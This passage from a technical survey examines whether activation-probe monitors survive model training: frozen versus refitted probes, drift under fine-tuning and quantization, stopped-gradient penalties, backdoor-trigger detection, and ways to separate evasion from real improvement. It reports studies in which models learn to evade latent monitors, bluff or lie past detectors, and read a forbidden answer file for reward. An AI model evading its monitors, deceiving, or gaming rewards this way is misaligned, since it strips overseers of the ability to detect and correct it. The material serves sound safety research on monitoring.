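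Real classes form clouds rather than single points, and a linear probe can then fail even though the classes have not merged. Suppose half the bad cases lie at (2, 0) and half at (−2, 0), while the good cases are split evenly between (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both classes have their mean at (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that when the class means coincide, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes the usual losses for fitting probes. Every linear score in the example has an AUROC of 0.5, but a rule that flags a case when its first coordinate is above 1 or below −1 makes no mistakes.

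Information theory gives the general rule. Let Y be the label, H(Y) its entropy (the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation), and L a probe's average log loss on new cases, in bits. The information that the activation h carries about Y then satisfies, apart from sampling error,

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − L.

With equal numbers of good and bad cases, the label's entropy, H(Y), is 1 bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations must hold at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. If its loss is 1 bit, the lower bound is 0, which is true of any activations. We therefore can't conclude from a probe's failure that the information is gone.

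Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran into this problem when they fitted classifiers to a model's final internal state and to its output scores, to see whether one held information that the other lacked. They did not treat the difference as evidence of lost information, because each classifier had limited capacity and only 20 training examples per class, and the test prompts followed a different template from the training prompts.

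Poor refits also occur in experiments on monitors. One run in Wehner and Fritz (2025), *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to prefer answers that a text classifier rated as less toxic. Afterwards, probes fitted before the training had an AUROC of 0.866, while newly fitted ones reached only 0.770. A new linear probe could have used the old direction, so the lower figure must partly reflect the fit. The likely cause is a shortage of toxic answers, since the training had cut their share from 23% to 11%. If those rates applied to the 500 answers used to fit a probe, the number of toxic examples would have fallen from 115 to 55. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call their results noisy, but the comparison suggests that if an old probe beats the refitted one on the same data, the experimenter should improve the refit before concluding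 that information was lost.

Low recall from a frozen monitor could come from a shift, a turn or a real loss. If the same monitor's AUROC is also low, a uniform shift can't be the whole explanation. If a well-fitted linear probe also fails, a turn can't be the whole explanation either. But the information may still be present at another layer, or in a form that only a non-linear probe can use.

### Training against frozen and updated probes

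*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared frozen and updated probes within one training procedure. Some researchers reject any training on probe scores, but the LessWrong post *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* calls blanket objections overblown.

For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. For honesty they used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in text before it answers. At each step the model wrote completions, the probes scored every token, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights to reduce the loss

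L = L_probe + β L_KL

L_probe = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)).

T is the set of completion tokens and z_k is the score from probe k. Some versions used a single probe, and others used 16 and flagged a token if any probe gave it a positive score. With a single probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token that scores −1 or below adds nothing. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The researchers computed it on benign exchanges so that the model would keep its general abilities. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

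The probe loss applies to completions of both harmful and benign prompts. A model can bring it to zero by writing harmless answers or by shifting all its activations in the same direction, as in the example.

The researchers tried three regimes for the probes:

- In the frozen regime, the probes kept their initial weights throughout.
- In the continuously updated regime, the probes resumed fitting from their current weights after every change to the model.
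- In the retrained regime, the researchers discarded the probes after every change to the model and fitted new ones from scratch.

Training against frozen probes lowered the average scores of both harmful and benign completions until the harmful average crossed the fixed boundary, but the two classes stayed apart. When the probes were refitted as the model changed, training changed the model's behaviour. The table shows an automated judge's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 40 requests not used in training.

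| Model and probes | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Each score comes from the training step where the model was least harmful on a separate set of prompts, considering only steps where it kept at least 95% of its original performance on general tests. Both kinds of updating did far better than freezing in every row. 40 requests are too few to rank the two kinds, particularly as a different one did better in each of the two Llama rows. Part of the improvement came from evasive or garbled replies.

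The honesty experiment used MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes when asked neutrally. Qwen3-14B was honest in 47% of cases before training. With continuously updated probes, the figure rose to 63% for one linear probe, 70% for 16 non-linear probes and 75% for 16 linear ones. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the training step with the highest honesty on the same 100 prompts. All three results also come from continuously updated probes, so we can't tell how much of the gain was due to the updating.

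In the harmfulness runs, the weight vectors of the updated linear probes turned by up to about 90°. The study concludes that the probes were following a representation that had moved. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because in a space with thousands of dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90° apart. Wehner and Fritz found that probes fitted to separate samples from one unchanged model pointed in quite different directions. Experimenters can measure this effect by refitting the probe several times on the original model and reporting those angles as a baseline.

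### How far the monitorability results reach

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to see whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. For the models trained against continuously updated probes, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The models trained against frozen probes had the same AUROC range for harmfulness. This result matters more for a study of evasion, because those models had got past their monitor and still gave harmful answers. Refitting the monitor would have let the defender rank examples by harmfulness again.

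The researchers trained the new probes on the original labelled texts, which they ran through the changed models. The results show that a changed model still represents harmful and benign text differently when it reads text it didn't write, but not that a probe fitted this way would flag harmful text the model writes itself. To test that, an experimenter would have to label the changed model's own completions and have enough harmful ones to fit and test a probe.

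One of the study's examples shows why the difference matters. After training, a Llama model answered a request about bombs with a dessert recipe, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The study takes this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. However, one would expect the same result from a probe that reacts to alarming words, and a deployer would count an alarm on a recipe as a false positive.

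The AUROC figures also come from whichever layer scored best. A deployer has to choose a layer before seeing the test results, and in the retrained regime some later layers became harder to monitor. It would be fairer to choose the layer on one set of examples and report the AUROC on another.

The held-out examples for these headline figures came from the same distribution as the examples used to fit the probes. A supplementary test applied the new probes to three other data sources for each property. For harmfulness, AUROC on those sources was between 0.91 and 1.00, so the result doesn't depend on a single dataset. For dishonesty, AUROC on MASK, which the study had used to measure the gain in honesty, was 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Training lowered it only slightly, but detection on MASK was already poor. The claim that monitoring survives is therefore weakest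 on the data used to show that honesty improved.

All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and training lasted only 30 to 50 steps. A larger model or a longer run might produce changes that refitting the probe can't compensate for. The study calls robustness under stronger optimisation an open question.

Its jailbreak tests also provide little evidence about a determined evader. The harmfulness of the continuously updated models stayed at or below 0.14 under two standard methods, but neither method accounted for the probes, and the study acknowledges that such tests can't establish that a model is secure.

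The safety gains also depended on nobody training the model further. Fine-tuning one of the continuously updated Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct with its normal safety training stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A provider that lets customers fine-tune such a model would have to measure its behaviour, and refit and test its monitor, after each run.

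### Behaviour missing from the labelled texts

A refitted probe can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the defender doesn't know about. In the example after the quarter turn, bad cases are at (0, 2) and good cases are at (0, −2). Suppose the model also misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and that its activations are then at (4, −2). The refitted probe, with w = (0, 1), gives these cases a score of −2, the same as the good ones, so it misses them all. A probe with w = (1, 1) would give both kinds of bad case a score of 2 and the good cases −2.

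A linear probe could therefore detect the hidden behaviour, but the labelled data give the defender no reason to choose (1, 1) over (0, 1). Both directions have an AUROC of 1 on the labelled texts and on held-out texts of the same kind. A larger sample is unlikely to help much. If one bad text in 10,000 contains the phrase, a random sample of 750 bad texts has about a 7% chance of including at least one such text. Refitting at every training step doesn't solve this, because it uses the same texts.

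How much refitting helps can depend on the data used. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* reports that, after a model had learned to evade its monitors, monitors refitted on its ordinary activations recovered little of the lost detection, whereas monitors fitted to known cases of evasion recovered nearly all of it. A defender can fit a monitor to such cases only after catching the model by some other means.

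Most other detectors for hidden behaviour have a similar limitation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reviewed methods for finding backdoors (behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), deliberate underperformance and censorship of particular topics. All but one required some knowledge of what to look for, and most needed labelled examples.

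Their own method needs neither. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's normal processing, but not how it responds to a trigger missing from those prompts. A prompt on which the two models' activations still differ widely may therefore be close to a trigger.

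Some triggers stood out much more clearly than others. One test model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts, compared with about 4 for near misses. Another model gave politically slanted answers only if a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. For that model, the difference was 7 standard deviations above the benign average on trigger prompts and 4 on near misses.

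The method also needs some test prompts that are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of synthetic prompts and deliberately included a few related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender with a narrower collection might see nothing unusual. If the method flags suspicious prompts, a person still has to read the model's answers and work out what the behaviour is. The defender can then label examples of the behaviour and add them to the data for the next refit.

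## Separate deliberate evasion from side effects of training

When a monitor's recall drops after training, the training may have rewarded low monitor scores, or it may have changed the model's activations for reasons unrelated to the monitor. An evaluator can't tell which from the drop alone. They also have to know what the training optimised and compare the result with a run that didn't reward low monitor scores.

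### Five sources of pressure on the score

The table orders training processes by how closely they tie the model to the monitor's score, starting with no connection.

| Process | What it optimises | Role of the monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Imitation of example answers, or a cheaper model with nearly the same outputs | None |
| Reinforcement learning on a task | Reward for the task | None |
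| Selection by score | The usual loss or reward, after which someone keeps the data or checkpoints with few alarms | Decides what to keep |
| Penalty meant to improve behaviour | The usual loss or reward, minus a penalty for high scores | Lower is better, by whatever route |
| Explicit evasion objective | Low scores while the behaviour continues | Lower is better if the behaviour survives |

The damage to the monitor doesn't have to follow the same order, because a long fine-tuning run with no monitor can change the activations more than a short run with a penalty.

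Selection is easy to overlook because the monitor doesn't appear in the loss. Suppose checkpoint A misbehaves in 10% of conversations and the monitor catches 90% of those, so alarms go off in 9% of conversations. Checkpoint B misbehaves in 12%, but the monitor catches only half of those, so the alarm rate is 6%. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with fewer alarms picks B, which behaves worse and is harder to monitor. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the alarms stop has the same effect.

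Selecting training data with a probe can also put very little pressure on the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a probe for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) to remove 30,000 answer pairs from a model's training data. The trained model was only slightly less sycophantic. A language model judge had found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, so there was little for the filter to remove.

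Explicitly training a model to evade a probe rewards different things from training it with a probe-based penalty, so results from one may not hold for the other. A model can satisfy a penalty by behaving well, in which case training may never produce evasion. An explicit evasion objective rules out that solution. Experiments with such objectives therefore show what optimisation can achieve, but a penalty might produce a different result.

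Reinforcement learning on a task can reward the misbehaviour itself. Fel and colleagues designed an arithmetic task in which a model could earn the full reward by reading the answer from a file, although its instructions told it not to read that file. The reward did not depend on any monitor, and ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

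### Duan's benchmark of routine updates

The most extensive measurements of drift without monitor pressure come from Duan's benchmark, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. The probes read the last token of a prompt to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. The benchmark calls the probe for this last task the refusal-compliance monitor.

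Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, merged LoRA adds these matrices to the weights afterwards, and QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model. Depending on the dataset, fine-tuning trained the model to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information from text.

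Duan tested two models, four monitors, twelve updates and six layers, with five probes per layer, each fitted to a different sample of the training data. This makes 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three kinds of quantization were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
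|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a large drop. At every cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Duan suggests that quantization affects the probes less because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

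All 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models, so the evidence is narrower than the cell count suggests. Merging a LoRA adapter made almost no difference to which cells degraded, so the two LoRA rows nearly duplicate each other. The rates are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often damages frozen probes, but weak evidence about how often it would do so on a much larger model.

The monitors also differed a great deal. The next table gives medians over all the updates, including quantization.

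| Monitor | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% |

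For three of the monitors, the loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate was four to eight times the loss of AUROC. The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 of AUROC but nearly 12 points of recall. The monitor for personal information was the exception, perhaps because it already caught few cases at such a strict threshold. These recall figures are noisy because no test set had more than about 150 negative examples. A 1% rate therefore allows a single false alarm, and one or two texts determine the threshold.

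Fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage to the monitor for personal information. Only 16 of the benchmark's 768 large drops followed quantization, so at least 344 of this monitor's 360 large drops followed fine-tuning, or at least 82% of its 420 fine-tuning cells. Fine-tuning on removing personal information harmed this monitor most, but fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal-compliance monitor fairly stable. An evaluator therefore can't predict the damage from an update's purpose alone.

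In a smaller check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The main figures may therefore understate the drift for a monitor that reads responses.

Realignment, the repair that needs no labels, worked in all 111 degraded cells where Duan tested it. These were 51 of the 54 cells for personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. Duan also tried replacing the fitted map with a random rotation or with a map fitted to wrongly paired texts. Both made detection worse, so the repair depended on matching each text's old and new activations. A map fitted without labels can't restore a distinction that the activations have lost, so the repair's success is good evidence that the updates had mostly moved the information.

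A deployer may have too many monitors to recheck them all after each update. Duan trained a model to predict large drops in probe performance from information available beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, ranking them by these predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. The predictor only slightly outperformed simple averages on a model it had not seen, and it had only two models to learn from.

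### Drift under reinforcement learning

Other work supports the view that updates often change where a model's activations encode a distinction without removing it. Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes held up better after model updates than standard probes. The angles that anchored probes use must therefore have changed less than the raw activations, at least in the ways that affect the probes.

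*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on grade-school maths by a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nabi fitted linear probes to both models to distinguish 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones. The AUROC was 1.00 before and after GRPO, but the cosine between the two models' probe directions averaged 0.445 across the layers, an angle of about 64°.

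Some of that angle would be there without any training, since two ways of estimating the direction within the original model already differed by about 32° on average. The task was also easy: a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99. Nabi scored each probe on its own model and never ran the old probe on the new model, so the result doesn't show that a frozen monitor would have failed.

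Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran the old probe. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward b for claiming that the conclusion follows, with no proof required. If it said that the conclusion doesn't follow, it had to list everything that does, and it received a reward r if a checker found the list correct. When the conclusion didn't follow, an honest attempt succeeded with probability p, so its average reward was p·r. When b was clearly larger than p·r, the model learned to bluff.

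Before this training, they had fitted a linear probe to distinguish puzzles with valid conclusions from those with invalid ones, and the reward didn't use its score. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the invalid puzzles as valid, in agreement with the models' false claims. In models that ended up honest, the probe was at least 91% accurate at the same threshold.

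A monitor that compared the model's claims with this probe would have missed most of the bluffs, even though no one had trained the model against the probe. If the reward had included the probe's score, the same readings would have looked like successful evasion. The probe may also have learned to track the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth. The model answered nearly all of these puzzles honestly at the start, so the data used to fit the probe could hardly separate the two. The shift in scores may therefore partly reflect the changed answer.

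Together, these studies show that the angle between the old and new directions is a poor guide to whether a monitor still works. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs on Mistral-7B, the direction representing harmfulness turned by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A more direct test is to run the old probe on the changed model at the old threshold.

### Run the same training without the monitor

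To measure the effect of pressure from the monitor, an evaluator needs a control run that is the same except without that pressure. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data, number of steps, learning rate and limit on how much the model may change.

Suppose recall is 0.90 before training, 0.65 after the control run and 0.25 after the run with pressure, all at the same false-positive rate. Recall fell by 65 points in the run with pressure, but it also fell by 25 points in the control run, so the remaining 40 points are attributable to the pressure. Without the control, the experimenter would have attributed all 65 points to the pressure.

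The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with probes refitted on each of the two trained models.

| Probe | Before | Control | Under pressure | Attributable to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 40 points |
| Refitted | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 10 points |

In this example, the pressure lowers recall by 40 points for a deployer who never refits the probe and by 10 points for one who refits it. If both refitted probes had reached 0.88, the pressure would have moved the signal without making it harder for a new probe to find.

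A simulation by Fel and colleagues illustrates why this comparison should include non-linear probes. They trained a small network on a task for which an unwanted feature was useful, and repeatedly removed the direction that carried the feature. When they recomputed the direction every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear signal between updates. When they did so every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, while a non-linear probe explained 99%. The network had no objective that rewarded hiding the feature, but kept using it because this still reduced its error on the task.

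Recall can also fall because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers per 1,000 prompts and the monitor catches 90 of them. If a penalty then eliminates 80 of those 90, the monitor catches 10 of the remaining 20, and recall falls from 90% to 50%. But the remaining answers are no harder to detect than before, and the monitor still misses 10. Evaluators should report missed cases per 1,000 prompts as well as recall. They can also run one fixed set of labelled texts through both trained models to check whether the activations for the same words have changed.

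A placebo run can test whether the effect comes from the monitor's signal or just from an extra term in the reward. Fel and colleagues penalised one set of runs along a random direction, and these models learned to open the forbidden file just as models did under ordinary training. Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training but ignored whether an answer was valid. In nine matched pairs where b was larger than p·r, five runs with the checker stayed honest or recovered and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

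One control run and one pressured run are rarely enough to separate deliberate evasion from side effects of training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models with the same reward, slightly below the threshold for honesty. The models looked alike for 30 steps, but only one ended up honest. In Duan's benchmark, repeating the safety fine-tuning with different random seeds changed the median AUROC loss by up to 0.024. A difference of that size between a control run and a pressured run could easily be due to chance.

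### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave's experiment used a lie detector to penalise deception, with the aim of improving the model's behaviour. Their dataset had 65,000 examples with paired truthful and deceptive answers, and the detector could affect the model only through the labels it helped to assign.

The rewards (2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie) explain why training could end in honesty or evasion. If the detector catches a type of lie with probability d, the average reward for that lie is

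2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

so lying pays better than honesty whenever d is below 1/3. A type of lie that the detector catches 80% of the time earns −0.4 on average, and the model does better to tell the truth. One that it catches only 20% of the time earns 1.4. A detector that is good on average can still leave a profitable kind of lie, and the outcome depends on whether training finds it.

The deception rate also depended on how much the model explored during training. The runs with rates above 85% used GRPO, where the model learns from answers it generates during training. With direct preference optimisation, where it learns from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers, the rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. This is consistent with the model having less opportunity to discover lies that the detector misses when it learns only from existing answers.

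GRPO still produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for moving away from the reference model was strong enough. A better detector leaves fewer lies that earn reward, and a stronger penalty discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give. A developer who tested such a detector only with direct preference optimisation could get unexpectedly bad results after switching to GRPO.

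### Stopping gradients at the probe

Some researchers hope to use a probe's score in training without ruining the probe, so they include the score in the reward but stop gradients from flowing through it. In their discussion of related work, Bottman and Oblomkov cite a finding by Fel and colleagues that a probe fitted before such training stays largely reliable. Fel and colleagues' experiments support this for the runs they evaluated, with some qualifications.

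Let z(y) be the probe's score for answer y, and π(y) the probability that the model gives this answer. Both depend on the model's weights. Training that lowers the expected score follows the gradient

∇E[z(y)] = E[z(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇z(y)].

The term with log π changes which answers the model gives, while E[∇z(y)] changes the score a given answer receives. Stopping the gradient through z(y) removes the second term.

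Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with a probe score of 2 half the time and a harmless answer with a score of −2 otherwise, so the expected score is 0. Training could reduce the share of harmful answers to 10%, which lowers the expected score to −1.6. It could also leave the answers alone and lower both scores by 1.6, which has the same effect on the penalty. Only the change in answers makes the model safer, while the shift in scores makes the monitor's threshold unreliable.

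With the gradient stopped, training doesn't directly push the model towards such a shift. If a change to the weights rotates the activations but leaves the probability of every answer the same, log π doesn't change, so the remaining term has no slope in that direction, however much the rotation would lower the score.

Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in the task with the forbidden file and in a test of harmful answers.

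| Test of the original probe | Before training | Gradient stopped | Gradient through the score | New linear probe after training through the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so 0.5 is chance. The harmfulness experiment also had a control without a harm penalty, in which the original probe stayed at 0.87, so drift can't explain the fall to between 0.58 and 0.64. To isolate the gradient further, Fel and colleagues started with a penalty that acted only through the model's word probabilities, then added one that passed through the probe. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 without this addition and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the figures were 0.84 and 0.74.

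In the forbidden-file task, every variant with a probe penalty almost eliminated the misbehaviour, including the one that passed gradients through the probe's score. The original probe still deteriorated. This wasn't evasion, because little misbehaviour remained for the probe to miss, but the probe would no longer have been reliable if the behaviour had returned.

The favourable result for stopped gradients has several limitations. The fall from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 could matter a lot at a strict threshold, and the harmfulness experiment had only one seed per setting. Most importantly, Fel and colleagues tested the probes by running the trained models on existing text, which consisted of answers from a public dataset and attempts recorded from the original model. These tests detect changes in how a model represents given words, but they would not detect a model that has learned to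 choose words the probe misses.

The main objection to relying on stopped gradients is that a model could still learn to evade the probe through trial and error. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise rewards that have no usable gradient. If a model produces a harmful answer that happens to get a low probe score, training reinforces it, and similar answers become more common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses and that earns more reward than honesty. A run that samples a million answers would produce about 100 such lies, and training could reinforce each of them. Short experiments may end before this has any visible effect.

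The objection is right about what the model writes. Cundy and Gleave's models evaded a detector that affected them only through labels, so evasion clearly doesn't require a gradient through the detector. The objection is less convincing if it means that stopping the gradient makes no difference, because the controlled comparisons show much less damage to the original probe when the gradient is stopped. Stopping the gradient protects the probe's reading of a given text, but training still pushes the model to write text that gets a low score.

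Fel and colleagues report that longer training can degrade the original probe even when a frozen copy of the model does the scoring. In their long runs, answers also turned into long moralising or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use. An evaluator who wants to rely on stopped gradients should therefore train for as long as the developer intends to, and label answers generated by the trained model.

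### The dispute over training on internals

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on the methods they use to see how it produced them. He believed that training against such a method teaches the model to defeat it, so developers lose the method when they most need it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with model internals in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argued that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that whether internals are a worse measure than behaviour is an empirical question. Internals might also help to specify things that outputs don't show, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. He did not claim that developers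 should already train frontier models this way.

Both sides can find support in the results of Fel and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, a company that develops such training methods. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral had fallen to 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. This is the loss Mowshowitz predicted. But new linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 on the same model, and a non-linear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04.

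A different kind of penalty did less damage. To reduce sycophancy, Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the sycophancy direction when choosing between answers, but not for representing sycophancy. The model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before this stage of training. The original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the classes perfectly. A rule against all training on internals would forbid both this penalty and the one that ruined the harmfulness probe.

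Fel and colleagues point out that developers already put indirect pressure on monitors when they adjust rewards in response to observed misbehaviour. This weakens the claim that keeping probe scores out of the loss shields a monitor from training pressure, but it doesn't show that adding direct pressure is safe. The researchers acknowledge that models may find forms of evasion that their tests don't cover, and that nobody knows whether the favourable results hold for frontier models.

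The sharpest disagreement is over whether a developer can train on one monitor and rely on another. For this to work, the second monitor must not influence the loss or the choice of data and checkpoints. It must also fail in different cases from the first, which keeping it out of training doesn't guarantee. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the penalty never used their scores.

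## Check whether the monitored behaviour survived

A low monitor score can mean either that the model evaded the monitor or that its behaviour improved. To tell which, the evaluator labels each reply for the monitored behaviour without using the monitor, then compares the labels with the monitor's flags.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour kept | Detection | Evasion |
| Behaviour lost | False alarm | Correctly passed |

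Only one of the four outcomes is evasion. The correctly passed replies may be good answers, refusals or gibberish.

### Three rates from the same hundred prompts

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to all 100 test prompts before training, and the monitor flags 95 of those replies. After training, 40 replies are harmful. The monitor flags 10 of these and none of the 60 harmless ones.

| Rate | Before | After | Question it answers |
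|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per prompt | 95% | 10% | How many alarms will the monitor raise? |
| Recall on harmful replies | 95% | 25% | How reliably does the monitor catch the harmful replies that remain? |
| Evasion per prompt | 5% | 30% | How often does a prompt lead to a harmful reply that the monitor misses? |

The drop in flags exaggerates the monitor's failure. If recall had stayed at 95%, the monitor would have flagged 38 of the 40 harmful replies, and flags would still have fallen by 57 points.

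If the deployer blocks every flagged reply, users receive 5 harmful replies before training and 30 afterwards, even though the model itself has become much less harmful. Recall alone doesn't show how many harmful replies get through.

It helps to compare results prompt by prompt. The monitor missed only 5 replies before training, so at least 25 of the 30 evasions come from prompts whose earlier replies it flagged, and those pairs of replies are the ones worth reading.

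### Replies that only look like evasion

An evaluator who labels the prompts instead of the replies will count improved behaviour as evasion. In the example, 90 of the 100 harmful prompts produce no flag, so this evaluator would report three times the true evasion rate.

Broken text and empty compliance are harder to recognise. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early jailbreak studies counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the models trained against updated probes often answered harmful requests with garbled text, a change of subject or unusable instructions, and explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. That test would have counted nearly all these replies as harmful.

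*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automated judge that scores how much useful information a reply gives about the forbidden request, so it measures the model's capability as well as its willingness to answer. The paper found that existing judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Many jailbreaks got the model to answer but also made its answers worse.

A model can appear to deceive when it is only repeating the same answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which they had to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. Two of the models each gave rivals the same answer in every trial, whatever the bit was. Those answers were false about half the time by chance (46.5% and 53.5% of trials). Reporting the rate of false answers separately for each value of the bit exposes this.

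Automated judges also make mistakes. Mu compared six of them with human labels on 330 replies that contained no outright refusal. Humans labelled 73 of these replies as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench agreed with the humans on 85.5% of the replies, but humans had labelled only 64.7% of its reported successes as successful. The published rates imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 harmless or useless replies. Its total of 85 was fairly close to the human total of 73, even though more than a third of the 85 were mislabelled.

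When the judge wrongly counts harmless replies as harmful, it inflates the evasion rate, because a good monitor leaves those replies unflagged. The judge's 30 errors came from 257 unsuccessful replies, a false-positive rate of about 12%. Suppose training eliminates the harmful behaviour and the monitor correctly flags none of 100 replies. A judge with this error rate would report about 12 evasions and a recall of zero, even though the monitor made no mistakes.

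JADES, the best judge in the comparison, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its false-positive rate on the same replies was 3.9%. JADES also did best on a second dataset, but that dataset came from its own developers, so the 330 replies are the fairer test.

Judge errors can also hide evasion. If the judge and the probe both react to alarming words, both will miss harmful instructions written in neutral language. The evaluator would then record a real evasion as a harmless reply.

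### Do probes detect the behaviour or the words around it?

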